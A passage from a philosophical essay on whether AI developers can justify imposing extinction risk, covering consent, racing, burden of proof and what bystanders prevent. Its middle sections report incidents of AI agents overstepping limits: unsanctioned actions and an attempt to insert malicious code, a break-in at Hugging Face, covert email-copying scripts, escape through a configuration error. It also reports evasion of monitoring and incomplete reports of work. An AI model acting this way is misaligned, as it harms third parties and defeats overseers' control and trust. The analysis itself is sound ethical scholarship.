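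To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases of this kind, each would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. No company could guarantee that total by itself, since its competitors' releases would also count toward it.

McCarthy's sliding scale has no threshold below which a risk needs no justification, because it requires each release to do enough good to justify its own risk. This test is harder for later releases to pass than it may appear. If one company's model can already help scientists cure a disease, a rival model released a month later with the same abilities adds little for patients but still adds its own chance of catastrophe.

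### Everyone or no one

When A tips his chemical into the river, each person downstream has a separate chance of swallowing a harmful dose. An extinction risk is shared, so either everyone dies or no one does. Suppose each of eight billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the risks are independent, between 7,700 and 8,300 people will almost certainly die. If the risk is shared, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise no one does.

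The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases. Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", but he doesn't think it proves that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is impermissible. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists disagree about whether this is a sound way to make decisions. Counting the people who would never be born makes the problem worse. On one conservative estimate, the Earth could be home to ten million billion people in future, so even a one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives. He now considers such arguments a detour when the people alive now are in danger.

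Theories of wronging disagree about whether it matters that a risk is shared. Ex ante contractualists have to treat the two cases alike, because each individual faces the same odds in both. If the risks are independent, somebody's death is foreseeable, so ex post contractualists give that person's objection its full weight. If the risk is shared, no death is foreseeable, so they may discount everyone's objection. On the harm-based view, imposing the independent risks is almost certain to wrong about 8,000 people, assuming it was unjustified, while imposing the shared risk is almost certain to wrong nobody.

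It would be odd to conclude that the shared risk matters less, since its worst outcome is so much worse. The disagreement also makes little difference at the risk levels many experts discuss. If an ex post contractualist multiplies each person's objection by a 10% risk, everyone on Earth still has a serious objection.

A shared risk of extinction avoids one kind of unfairness, since nobody would survive at anyone else's expense and the people who might die are mostly the same people who might benefit. By contrast, if a technology were certain to kill a tenth of humanity and benefit the rest, the survivors would gain at the expense of the dead.

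### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a single patient. He argues that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

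His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit falls to 33%, which is still far above most estimates of the risk.

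Bostrom is right that roulette offers B nothing, whereas AI might offer people a great deal. This difference matters because A's game is impossible to justify largely because it is frivolous. But his formula uses only average life expectancy, which can't show that a risk is justified to each person who faces it. If a technology were certain to kill nine people in ten and give the survivors 1,400 years each, it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but hardly anyone would think this justified using it.

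He could answer that the risk of extinction is shared, so nobody would die for the sake of the survivors. But some people have more to gain than others. Suppose success would leave everyone with 60 years to live. An old woman who now expects to live another ten years would gain life expectancy at any risk below 83%, while a teenager who already expects 60 would have no reason to accept any risk. The companies would then be gambling with the lives of the young mainly for the benefit of the old. If success would instead give people 1,400 years, nearly everyone would gain life expectancy, so the justification depends heavily on how much one believes AI could do for medicine.

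The model also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom makes clear. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that many people alive today care about what happens after they die. Extinction would frustrate that concern even if the gamble raised their own life expectancy.

### Curiosity and rescue

Some defenders of AI appeal to benefits other than longer lives. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström describes this as the risk Aaronson would accept because AI might save humanity from other dangers, but Aaronson defined it only in terms of knowledge.

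The difference matters because curiosity is a weaker justification than rescue. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million deaths on average, and it is hard to see how learning the true theory of quantum gravity could justify that to someone who isn't interested in physics. A Faust parameter also describes only the risk one person would accept. If any developer can go ahead alone, the risk everybody faces depends on whichever developer has the highest Faust parameter.

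Aaronson explains in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he never meant 0.02 as an estimate of the danger. He does estimate about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity. Before AI, he already thought an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much more likely than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other threats. If he is right, building AI may not lower humanity's overall chance of survival.

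Such an offset may not make the risk acceptable. Suppose a doctor secretly gives B a drug that has a 2% chance of killing him but removes a 2% chance of dying from a disease he doesn't know he has. B's prospects are no worse than before, so on a theory that measures the burden by expected harm, the doctor has nothing to justify. But B could still complain that the decision was his to make.

An offset also can't justify more danger than is needed to get it. If the doctor could have cured the same disease by waiting a week for a safer drug, the benefit doesn't excuse using the dangerous one. So we have to ask what would be lost by building AI more slowly.

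Bostrom estimates that about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of humanity. Even if superintelligence prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. In his own more detailed models, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, but it is to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low. For many sets of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

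In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, hopes that AI will cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but writes that "building it too fast is reckless". He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. He opposed a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By September 2026, he had changed his mind, after AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. If he is right about what a delay could achieve, the medical benefits may justify building superintelligence eventually, but not building it in a hurry.

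*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether general intelligence is good for the species that has it, goes further than asking for a delay. It argues that research on giving AI human values skips the earlier question of whether anyone should build generally intelligent machines at all. If general intelligence is dangerous by nature, better engineering may not make it safe. The paper therefore appeals to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid an action that might do grave harm even when the evidence is incomplete.

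Bostrom would answer that not building AI is dangerous too, so caution doesn't clearly favour either choice. This is a good reply if the question is only which choice leads to fewer deaths, but it is less convincing if the question is whether either choice wrongs anyone. A company that declines to build superintelligence doesn't impose heart disease on people. People with heart disease may have a claim to help, but it would be surprising if that claim entitled them to have a company risk everyone else's lives.

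### Who could give permission

A heart surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement, however much the operation would help. In Bostrom's analogy, the patient decides for himself, but with superintelligence, a few developers would be deciding for everyone. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He suspects most ordinary people would think it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in return for living to a thousand. A defender of Bostrom's model could reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism and objects to it when everyone's life is at stake.

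In his own 2025 paper, however, Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can govern a project that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead. Even if only one person in a billion objected to superintelligence, there would be eight vetoes. But if people don't have a veto, some will face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström takes this dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that a procedure which gives individuals no way to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent.

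Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He points out that no such elections have taken place. In his later essay, he suggests that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Collective consent can't fully replace individual consent. If 70% of humanity voted for superintelligence, 2.4 billion people would not have agreed, and young children couldn't vote at all. On theories that treat consent as a way of giving up a right, nobody, including a majority, can give up another person's right, so the minority would keep their rights after the vote.

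It could still help justify acting against those rights. If people could stop the companies, they would no longer be at the mercy of a few executives, which would answer the complaint about domination that Maheshwari and Nyholm describe. A vote would also show whether the people who are supposed to benefit think the benefits are worth the danger. Governments regulate traffic and power stations in a similar way. Pedestrians, for example, can vote for a lower speed limit, even though nobody asks each of them for permission.

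The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns the size of the risk. The second is harder to justify by risk alone, because if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public would have much less danger to consent to. Häggström gives a different reason for requiring public support. He expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes wrong, and he thinks people should have a say in that too. The statement does not specify how much support would be enough, or whether it would have to come from every country.

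Aaronson questions whether anyone needs such permission, since nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or the car on the world. He also asks what right anyone has to take AI away from people who already have it. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT when he wrote. This is a fair objection to requiring a vote for every disruptive invention. But ChatGPT's users have agreed to use a chatbot, not to risk extinction, and they can't agree for people who have never used it. The inventors of the printing press also didn't believe that it might kill everyone, whereas Amodei, according to Häggström, put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25% in 2023.

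Häggström also mentions polls suggesting that, at least in the West, most people would like to slow the race to superintelligence. These polls make it harder for the companies to claim that the public would agree if asked, although answering a poll isn't an informed refusal, just as signing up for ChatGPT isn't informed consent.

Amodei accepts that society must have a say in how people use AI, and thinks a slower pace would allow more time for public debate. But a say in how people use a technology is less than a say in whether to risk creating it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

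### If we don't build it, someone else will

Developers have another justification, which doesn't depend on the benefits of AI outweighing its risks. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it may be better for a careful company to get there first. Häggström thinks this belief helps explain how the leading companies began. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. He adds that this explanation doesn't necessarily excuse the companies.

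If the claim means only that a rival would take the same risk, it is a poor excuse. Suppose C will play Russian roulette on B if A doesn't. B is in no more danger because A plays instead of C, but A still puts him at risk, and A can't justify the game by saying that C would have played.

The company has a better excuse if it makes people safer than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a passenger who has had one glass of wine takes the wheel of a bus from a drunk driver. The passenger now imposes a risk on everyone aboard, but a much smaller one than they faced before. The others would have little to complain about, provided that the passenger really is more sober than the driver and couldn't have stopped the bus instead.

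In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims to be in roughly this position. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He believes good choices can make the risk very small, though no one can reduce it to zero. He founded Anthropic partly on the theory that a careful company could reduce the overall risk by publishing its safety methods and attracting talented people, which would force its rivals to become more careful too.

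He admits that this strategy works best if Anthropic is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether the company has made people safer therefore depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. His point about the odds also makes developers more responsible for the risk, since a person who could easily remove a bullet has less excuse for leaving it in.

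The bus passenger's last condition, that he can't simply stop, is the most doubtful here. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) dispute that racing is the safe response. They argue that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also start a war, for instance if a government feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and it could lead developers to neglect safety and lose control of what they build.

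Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. If that is correct, American companies may be helping to create the rival they cite to justify themselves. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race.

Some people inside the companies accept few justifications for building advanced AI except that others may build it anyway. One philosopher, who joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its models, thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify it. In his view, the only workable defence of trying to build superintelligence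 is that someone else may do so anyway. He would support the right kind of international agreement to stop everyone, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone.

This position is coherent, and each company can invoke it by pointing to the others. But it can't justify what the companies do as a group, unless some outsider would race ahead even if they all stopped. Häggström compares their behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by being selfish but all end up worse off when everyone is. Even if each company's actions are justified, the people at risk may still have a complaint against the companies jointly, or against the governments that could have restrained them.

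### Who has to show that the risk is small

A developer might avoid most of these arguments by showing that its systems pose very little risk. Anthropic released a redacted risk report in August 2026. Amodei has also committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wants the law to require developers to assess the risks of models they sell.

If a careful assessment found that a release had almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, the release might need no more justification than an everyday act like making toast. Häggström thinks developers are far from this point, and puts the current risk well above 10 percent. He admits that others may dispute his figure, but argues that companies have to show that the risk is small before a release.

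He also thinks their tests are circular, because the testers have to trust the model whose trustworthiness they are testing. If a model is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are the first people it could manipulate. Evaluators from outside the company would be under less commercial pressure but would have the same problem.

Contractualism gives a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Someone who endangers others owes them a justification, and they don't have to prove that he has none. B can object to the gun without knowing how many chambers are loaded. A developer that can't say how dangerous its system is might turn out to have imposed only a tiny risk, as the physicists at Trinity did, but it can't yet justify that risk to the people who face it.

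## What a bystander prevents under each view

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model, and the release has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The figures are only illustrative. Either everyone will die or nobody will, but the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Suppose also that the company has no adequate justification for the release, although people disagree about whether real releases are justified.

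Bystanders could campaign against the release, with a 20% chance of stopping it. They could do safety work that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% before the release. They could come up with an unforeseen defence that lowers the risk from 5% to 4% after the release. Or they could ignore AI and build a shield against an asteroid that also has a 5% chance of killing everyone, lowering that risk to 4%.

Each effort averts 80 million expected deaths. The campaign has a 20% chance of averting 400 million, and each of the others removes one percentage point of risk from eight billion people. The efforts avert very different numbers of wrongs, though someone who cared only about the number of deaths would have no reason to prefer one to another. The table's two exposure columns apply the completed-wrong view and count only the wrong of putting someone at risk.

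| Effort | Expected deaths averted | Wrongs of exposure averted, if wrongs are all-or-nothing | Wrongs of exposure averted, if wrongs come in degrees | Expected wrongs averted on the harm-based view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign with a 20% chance of stopping the release | 80 million | 1.6 billion in expectation | 1.6 billion in expectation | 80 million |
| Safety work before the release | 80 million | None | None entirely, but each of eight billion shrinks by a fifth | 80 million |
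| Late defence that nobody foresaw | 80 million | None | None | 80 million |
| Asteroid shield | 80 million | None | None | None |

### How the numbers differ

On the completed-wrong view, the release would wrong all eight billion people. A campaign with a 20% chance of stopping it would therefore prevent an expected 1.6 billion wrongs. That is 20 times the expected number of deaths it would prevent, because only one such release in 20 would kill anyone.

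The smaller the risk, the larger this ratio. Suppose another campaign is certain to stop a release with a 1% risk. It also averts 80 million expected deaths, but it averts eight billion wrongs. If wrongs are all-or-nothing and a 1% risk is still unjustified, someone who counted wrongs would much prefer the campaign against the less dangerous release. This is a reason to think that wrongs come in degrees. If exposing someone to a 1% risk is a fifth as serious as exposing them to a 5% risk, the two campaigns avert the same amount of wrongdoing.

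The safety work does not reduce the number of people the company wrongs, because at 4% it still exposes everyone to an unjustified risk. But if the seriousness of a wrong is proportional to the risk, the work makes each of the eight billion wrongs a fifth less serious. Together, these reductions equal 1.6 billion wrongs of the original seriousness, as many as the campaign averts.

Whether cutting the risk from 5% to 4% reduces the wrong by a fifth depends on why imposing the risk is wrong. A proportional reduction fits naturally with Unificationism, which holds that risking a death is wrong because killing is wrong, and with McCarthy's view, which measures the burden on each person by expected harm. It fits less naturally if the company wrongs people by treating their lives as its own to gamble with, since a company that accepts a 4% chance of killing everyone shows them hardly more respect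 than one that accepts 5%. The complaint that the company dominates people doesn't shrink, because it has just as much power over them at 4%.

On the harm-based view, the release would wrong 400 million people in expectation, and each of the three efforts directed at AI prevents 80 million of these wrongs on average. Each effort has a 1% chance of saving eight billion people from being wronged and a 99% chance of making no difference. The campaign, for example, makes a difference only if it succeeds (20%) and the model would have killed everyone (5%), which has a combined probability of 1%.

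The two views disagree most about a campaign that stops a model that would have been harmless. On the completed-wrong view, the campaigners prevented eight billion wrongs, while on the harm-based view they prevented none, though they had good reason to try. If the campaign succeeds, nobody will find out whether the model would have been harmless.

People who hold the completed-wrong view but count killing as a further wrong should add 80 million expected killings to the wrongs that the campaign, the safety work and the late defence each prevent. On this count, the late defence prevents wrongs, unlike the asteroid shield, which prevents none. McCarthy can't add these killings, because on his theory a death doesn't add a second infringement.

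On the risk-as-harm view, the asteroid shield also reduces the harm of being exposed to the asteroid, but it still prevents no wrong, because nobody inflicts that harm.

The campaign's figure also depends on what rival companies do. If there is an even chance that a competitor would release an equally dangerous model instead, the campaign averts only 800 million wrongs and 40 million deaths. The figure also counts one wrong for each person exposed. If wrongful acts are counted instead, the campaign has a 20% chance of preventing one. It is a further question whether averting any of these wrongs matters beyond averting the deaths.

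### Safety work that makes a release permissible

So far we have assumed that the release is unjustified at both 5% and 4%. If the model's benefits justified a 4% risk but not a 5% risk, the safety work would turn a wrongful release into a permissible one. The safety work would then avert all eight billion wrongs of exposure, five times as many as the campaign averts in expectation.

On the harm-based view, the number of wrongs averted depends on whether imposing a justified risk can wrong the people who die from it. If it can, the safety work still averts 80 million expected wrongs. If it can't, the work averts all 400 million, because nobody who died from the remaining 4% risk would have a complaint. But the work still averts only 80 million expected deaths, and the other 320 million remain without counting as wrongs. So the number of wrongs can fall a lot without making anyone much safer.

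A sharp line between permissible and wrongful risks also makes it hard to assign credit for safety work. Suppose five research teams each reduce the risk by one percentage point, taking it from 9% to 4%, and 4% is the highest risk the benefits can justify. The last team seems to avert eight billion wrongs and the others none, even though all five did equally useful work and could have done it in any order. It would be more sensible to credit them jointly.

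OpenAI has used a rule of this kind for its own releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI may deploy such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm has Critical capability and also requires safeguards during development. Under this rule, better safeguards can make it acceptable to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. But OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, and the people at risk may reasonably want a stricter standard. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

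Safety research can also make a release harder to justify. Suppose outside researchers discover a cheap way to lower the risk from 5% to 4%, and the company ignores it. The model is no more dangerous than before, but the company has less excuse for the danger because it could easily have reduced it. Under Judge Hand's formula, leaving out the precaution might be negligent. The researchers haven't wronged anyone by making the discovery, but without it the release might have been permissible.

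The effect of testing depends even more on what the company does next. Suppose a perfectly reliable test will show that the model's risk is either 8% or 2%, and the two results are equally likely. If the company releases the model whatever the result, the average risk is still 5% and the test saves nobody. If it releases the model only when the result is 2%, the expected number of deaths falls from 400 million to 80 million. On the completed-wrong view, the test then also prevents at least four billion wrongs in expectation, because half the time the company exposes nobody. If imposing a 2% risk is permissible, the test prevents all eight billion wrongs.

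### Defences the developer can foresee

The late defence does not prevent a wrong of exposure because nobody could have foreseen it. But suppose the company knew before the release that a government laboratory was certain to finish the defence in time. The evidence-relative risk at release would then have been 4% instead of 5%, and the laboratory's work would count as safety work even though it was finished after the release. If the available evidence had given the laboratory only an even chance of success, the company would have imposed a risk of 4.5%.

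It follows that a bystander can reduce the wrong of exposure by showing, before the release, that a defence is on its way. Suppose two charities are equally likely to develop the same defence, but the first publishes its plans and the second keeps them secret. Both avert the same number of deaths, but only the first reduces the wrong of exposure. If it later abandoned its plans, it would no longer avert the deaths, but the company would still have acted on evidence of a smaller risk.

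This oddity results from treating risk as relative to evidence. If wrongfulness depends on objective risk instead, secrecy makes no difference. If it was already settled at the time of the release that scientists would develop the defence, the objective risk was lower from the start, whether or not anyone knew.

Letting a developer count other people's work in its own favour may also seem too generous. Suppose that B's neighbour hears A spin the cylinder and pushes B out of the way nine times out of ten. B's chance of being shot falls from one in six to one in 60, but A has done nothing to make the game safer and is forcing the neighbour to protect B. So A may wrong B less than he otherwise would, but the neighbour also has a complaint against him. Similarly, a company that releases a dangerous model because it expects hospitals, governments and other companies to cope imposes a smaller risk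 of death, but also places a large burden on those institutions.

### A release that goes on

Pulling a trigger takes a moment, but a company usually runs a model for months or years after releasing it. If the company imposes the risk by running the model, the wrong may continue for as long as the model runs. Similarly, a man who locks someone in a cellar wrongs her until she gets out. A neighbour who frees her on the second day can't undo the first day's wrong, but he prevents it from continuing.

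Suppose the 5% risk covers five years of operation and is the same each year, at about 1.02%. If the first year passes safely and bystanders then persuade the company to withdraw the model, they avert the remaining risk of about 4%, or roughly 320 million expected deaths. On the completed-wrong view, they also end an unjustified imposition on eight billion people, even though they act after the release.

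How many wrongs this prevents depends on how we count them. If the company commits one long wrong against each person, the bystanders shorten eight billion wrongs but don't prevent any of them entirely. If it commits a new wrong against each person every day, they prevent trillions, and counting by the hour would make that figure 24 times larger. Since the choice of unit is arbitrary, it makes more sense to ask how much risk the company would have gone on imposing.

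Continued operation also changes the value of a late defence. If scientists find the defence after a year, the company's decision to keep running the model imposes a smaller risk from then on. The defence can therefore reduce the wrong of the remaining four years, but not of the first.

Some releases can't be ended this way. If the company has published the model for anyone to download and run, withdrawing it from its own computers doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded. The company may have a duty to warn people or help them defend themselves, but it can't stop exposing them to the risk simply by changing its mind.

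### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

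The maintainer's refusal resembles the late defence because the software's users were already exposed to some danger when the code arrived. On the harm-based view, the maintainer may have prevented wrongs against them. On the completed-wrong view, the refusal came too late to prevent the wrong of exposure, if there was one, but it may have prevented the further wrong of harming them.

AISI might have had a good justification for imposing the risk, because it was trying to reduce a larger one. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse to find out how dangerous the models could be, so that people could deal with the danger before more capable models were in wide use. However, AISI admits that its staff had judged the arrangement acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. A test that was once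 justified may therefore have become unjustified, even though its rules stayed the same.

AISI was arguably entitled to count on the maintainer's refusal, since software projects normally check outside contributions, and the risk it imposed would then have been smaller from the start. But AISI reports that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A tester can expect some vigilance from strangers but can't rely on it every time. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so it left more to those strangers than it needed to.

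AISI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 28 July, and the institute stopped every run of the exercise within an hour. Stopping them prevented whatever risk the remaining runs would have imposed, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which it doesn't name. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the agents gained control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

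The two views therefore agree about Hugging Face but may disagree about its users. The company suffered actual harm because it had to close the security holes and rebuild some of its systems. On the harm-based view, the company has a complaint if that harm came from an unjustified risk, but a user whose data and models were untouched has none. On the completed-wrong view, an unjustified test could also have wronged the users by exposing them to the chance of a much worse attack.

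Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A lack of malice distinguishes OpenAI from someone who attacks a company on purpose, but it doesn't show that the risk was justified, just as drunk driving isn't justified by the driver's not intending to hit anyone.

What OpenAI could have foreseen matters more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In its technical report, OpenAI lists agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. If a careful operator would have taken these as evidence that the tests were becoming more dangerous, the evidence-relative risk on 11 July was higher than OpenAI thought.

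If an outside reviewer had persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests after the outage, the reviewer could have prevented a wrong against Hugging Face on either view. On the completed-wrong view, the reviewer could also have saved the users from any unjustified exposure, as a successful campaign would. The people at Hugging Face who detected and contained the attack could only limit its effects, though they acted before OpenAI recognized the danger. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July.

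In a later incident, nobody intervened, so no bystander prevented anything on either view. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reported. The agent never ran them, and no email went out. On the harm-based view, this incident wronged nobody. On the completed-wrong view, whether it wronged anyone depends on how likely the agent was to run the scripts and whether OpenAI could justify that risk.

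### The pauses and the shelved release

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October.

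How much risk a pause removes depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from operating dangerous models, 11 days without them removes 11 days of that risk. But if it comes from a fixed number of training runs that OpenAI will still complete later, the pause only postpones the danger unless the company makes the runs safer in the meantime. OpenAI says it did so by having AI agents try to escape from its research systems, fixing the flaws they found and blocking internet access before restarting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In the worked example, the lasting benefit of the pause came from this safety work rather than the delay.

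Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If the company can accept this after a break-in, it seems reasonable for it to have done so before, at least once there were signs of danger. This makes the earlier risk harder to justify, though it doesn't show that OpenAI already knew how to build such a system.

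A company that pauses is more like A putting the revolver down than a neighbour taking it from him, so it is not a bystander. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research are closer to being bystanders. In October, they disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but that they had not verified this. If the patches work, the evaluators helped reduce the objective risk. But until someone checks, an outsider shouldn't assume that the danger has gone.

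In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. These faults could matter a great deal to users without posing a risk to eight billion people. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November.

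If GPT-6.2 was as dangerous as GPT-6.1 would have been, shelving GPT-6.1 only delayed the risk by about two months. If OpenAI would otherwise have released both, shelving it removed one of two impositions. If GPT-6.2 was safer, the decision also reduced the risk that remained. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading some forms of monitoring. But these comparisons are with a model already on the market, not with GPT-6.1. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet, so the risk doesn't depend only on the model's own tendencies.

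By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether to train further models, not just whether to release them. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) summarizes an Axios report on these disputes, which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with them. It cautions that much of the information about unreleased models is anonymous, and that the report contains no comparable measurements of how well the companies can control these models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins with training. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve safety. If training and internal use already put outsiders at risk, a campaign that stops only the release can't prevent all of that exposure.

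## Whether preventing a wrong counts for more than averting a natural risk

In the worked example, the campaign against the release and the asteroid shield each avert 80 million expected deaths, but only the campaign can stop a company from wronging anyone. If the two cost the same and a donor could fund only one, many people would choose the campaign, if only because preventing a wrong breaks the tie, but that choice is surprisingly hard to justify.

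### The bystander at the bridge

Segev's *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?* starts from a familiar case in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone on a bridge can stop it by pushing a man in front of it. Anyone who judges acts only by their outcomes should approve, since one person dies instead of five. Most other people think pushing the man is wrong. Segev calls such an act deontological wrongdoing, meaning it is wrong because it breaks a moral constraint, not because its outcome is bad.

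Suppose a bystander can offer the would-be killer a drink that will put him to sleep and make him forget the whole thing. Most people feel she should offer it. But the usual theories of why it is wrong to push the man do not explain why she should stop someone else from pushing him.

If pushing is wrong because it does harm, the bystander breaks no constraint by not intervening, because she only allows harm. If it is wrong because the killer intends harm, the constraint normally covers only harm a person does himself, but Segev considers extending it to harm a person intentionally allows. The bystander would then act wrongly if she held back to save the five, but not if she was too lazy to get up, which seems backwards. If pushing is wrong because it uses the man as a means, we would have to say that the bystander also uses him by not rescuing him. That would also make it wrong to leave a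 man who had simply fallen onto the tracks, even though pulling him clear would let the trolley kill five others.

These theories may even imply that the bystander should keep the drink to herself. Under them, people should normally bring about the better outcome when they can do so without personal sacrifice and without breaking a constraint, and she can do that by sitting still.

Segev finds no such puzzle when an act is wrong because of its bad outcome. If it is better that someone lives, that is a reason not to kill her and equally a reason to stop others from killing her. So we don't need a special theory to explain why bystanders should stop a company from killing eight billion people. The puzzle concerns only any wrongness that the deaths don't explain.

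### Three attempts at a solution

One solution is that everyone has a duty to minimize violations of moral constraints, including other people's violations. This gives the bystander a reason to offer the drink, but most believers in constraints would find it too radical. They think each person has a special duty not to commit violations himself, and should not kill one person even to stop others from killing two.

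Another solution is that the man on the bridge might have a right to be protected from being pushed, as well as a right not to be pushed. Segev suspects that this only restates the intuition. The man's right to defend himself does not settle the matter either. He may be entitled to fight back because morality does not require him to sacrifice his life for the five, but a bystander who isn't risking her life can't use that justification.

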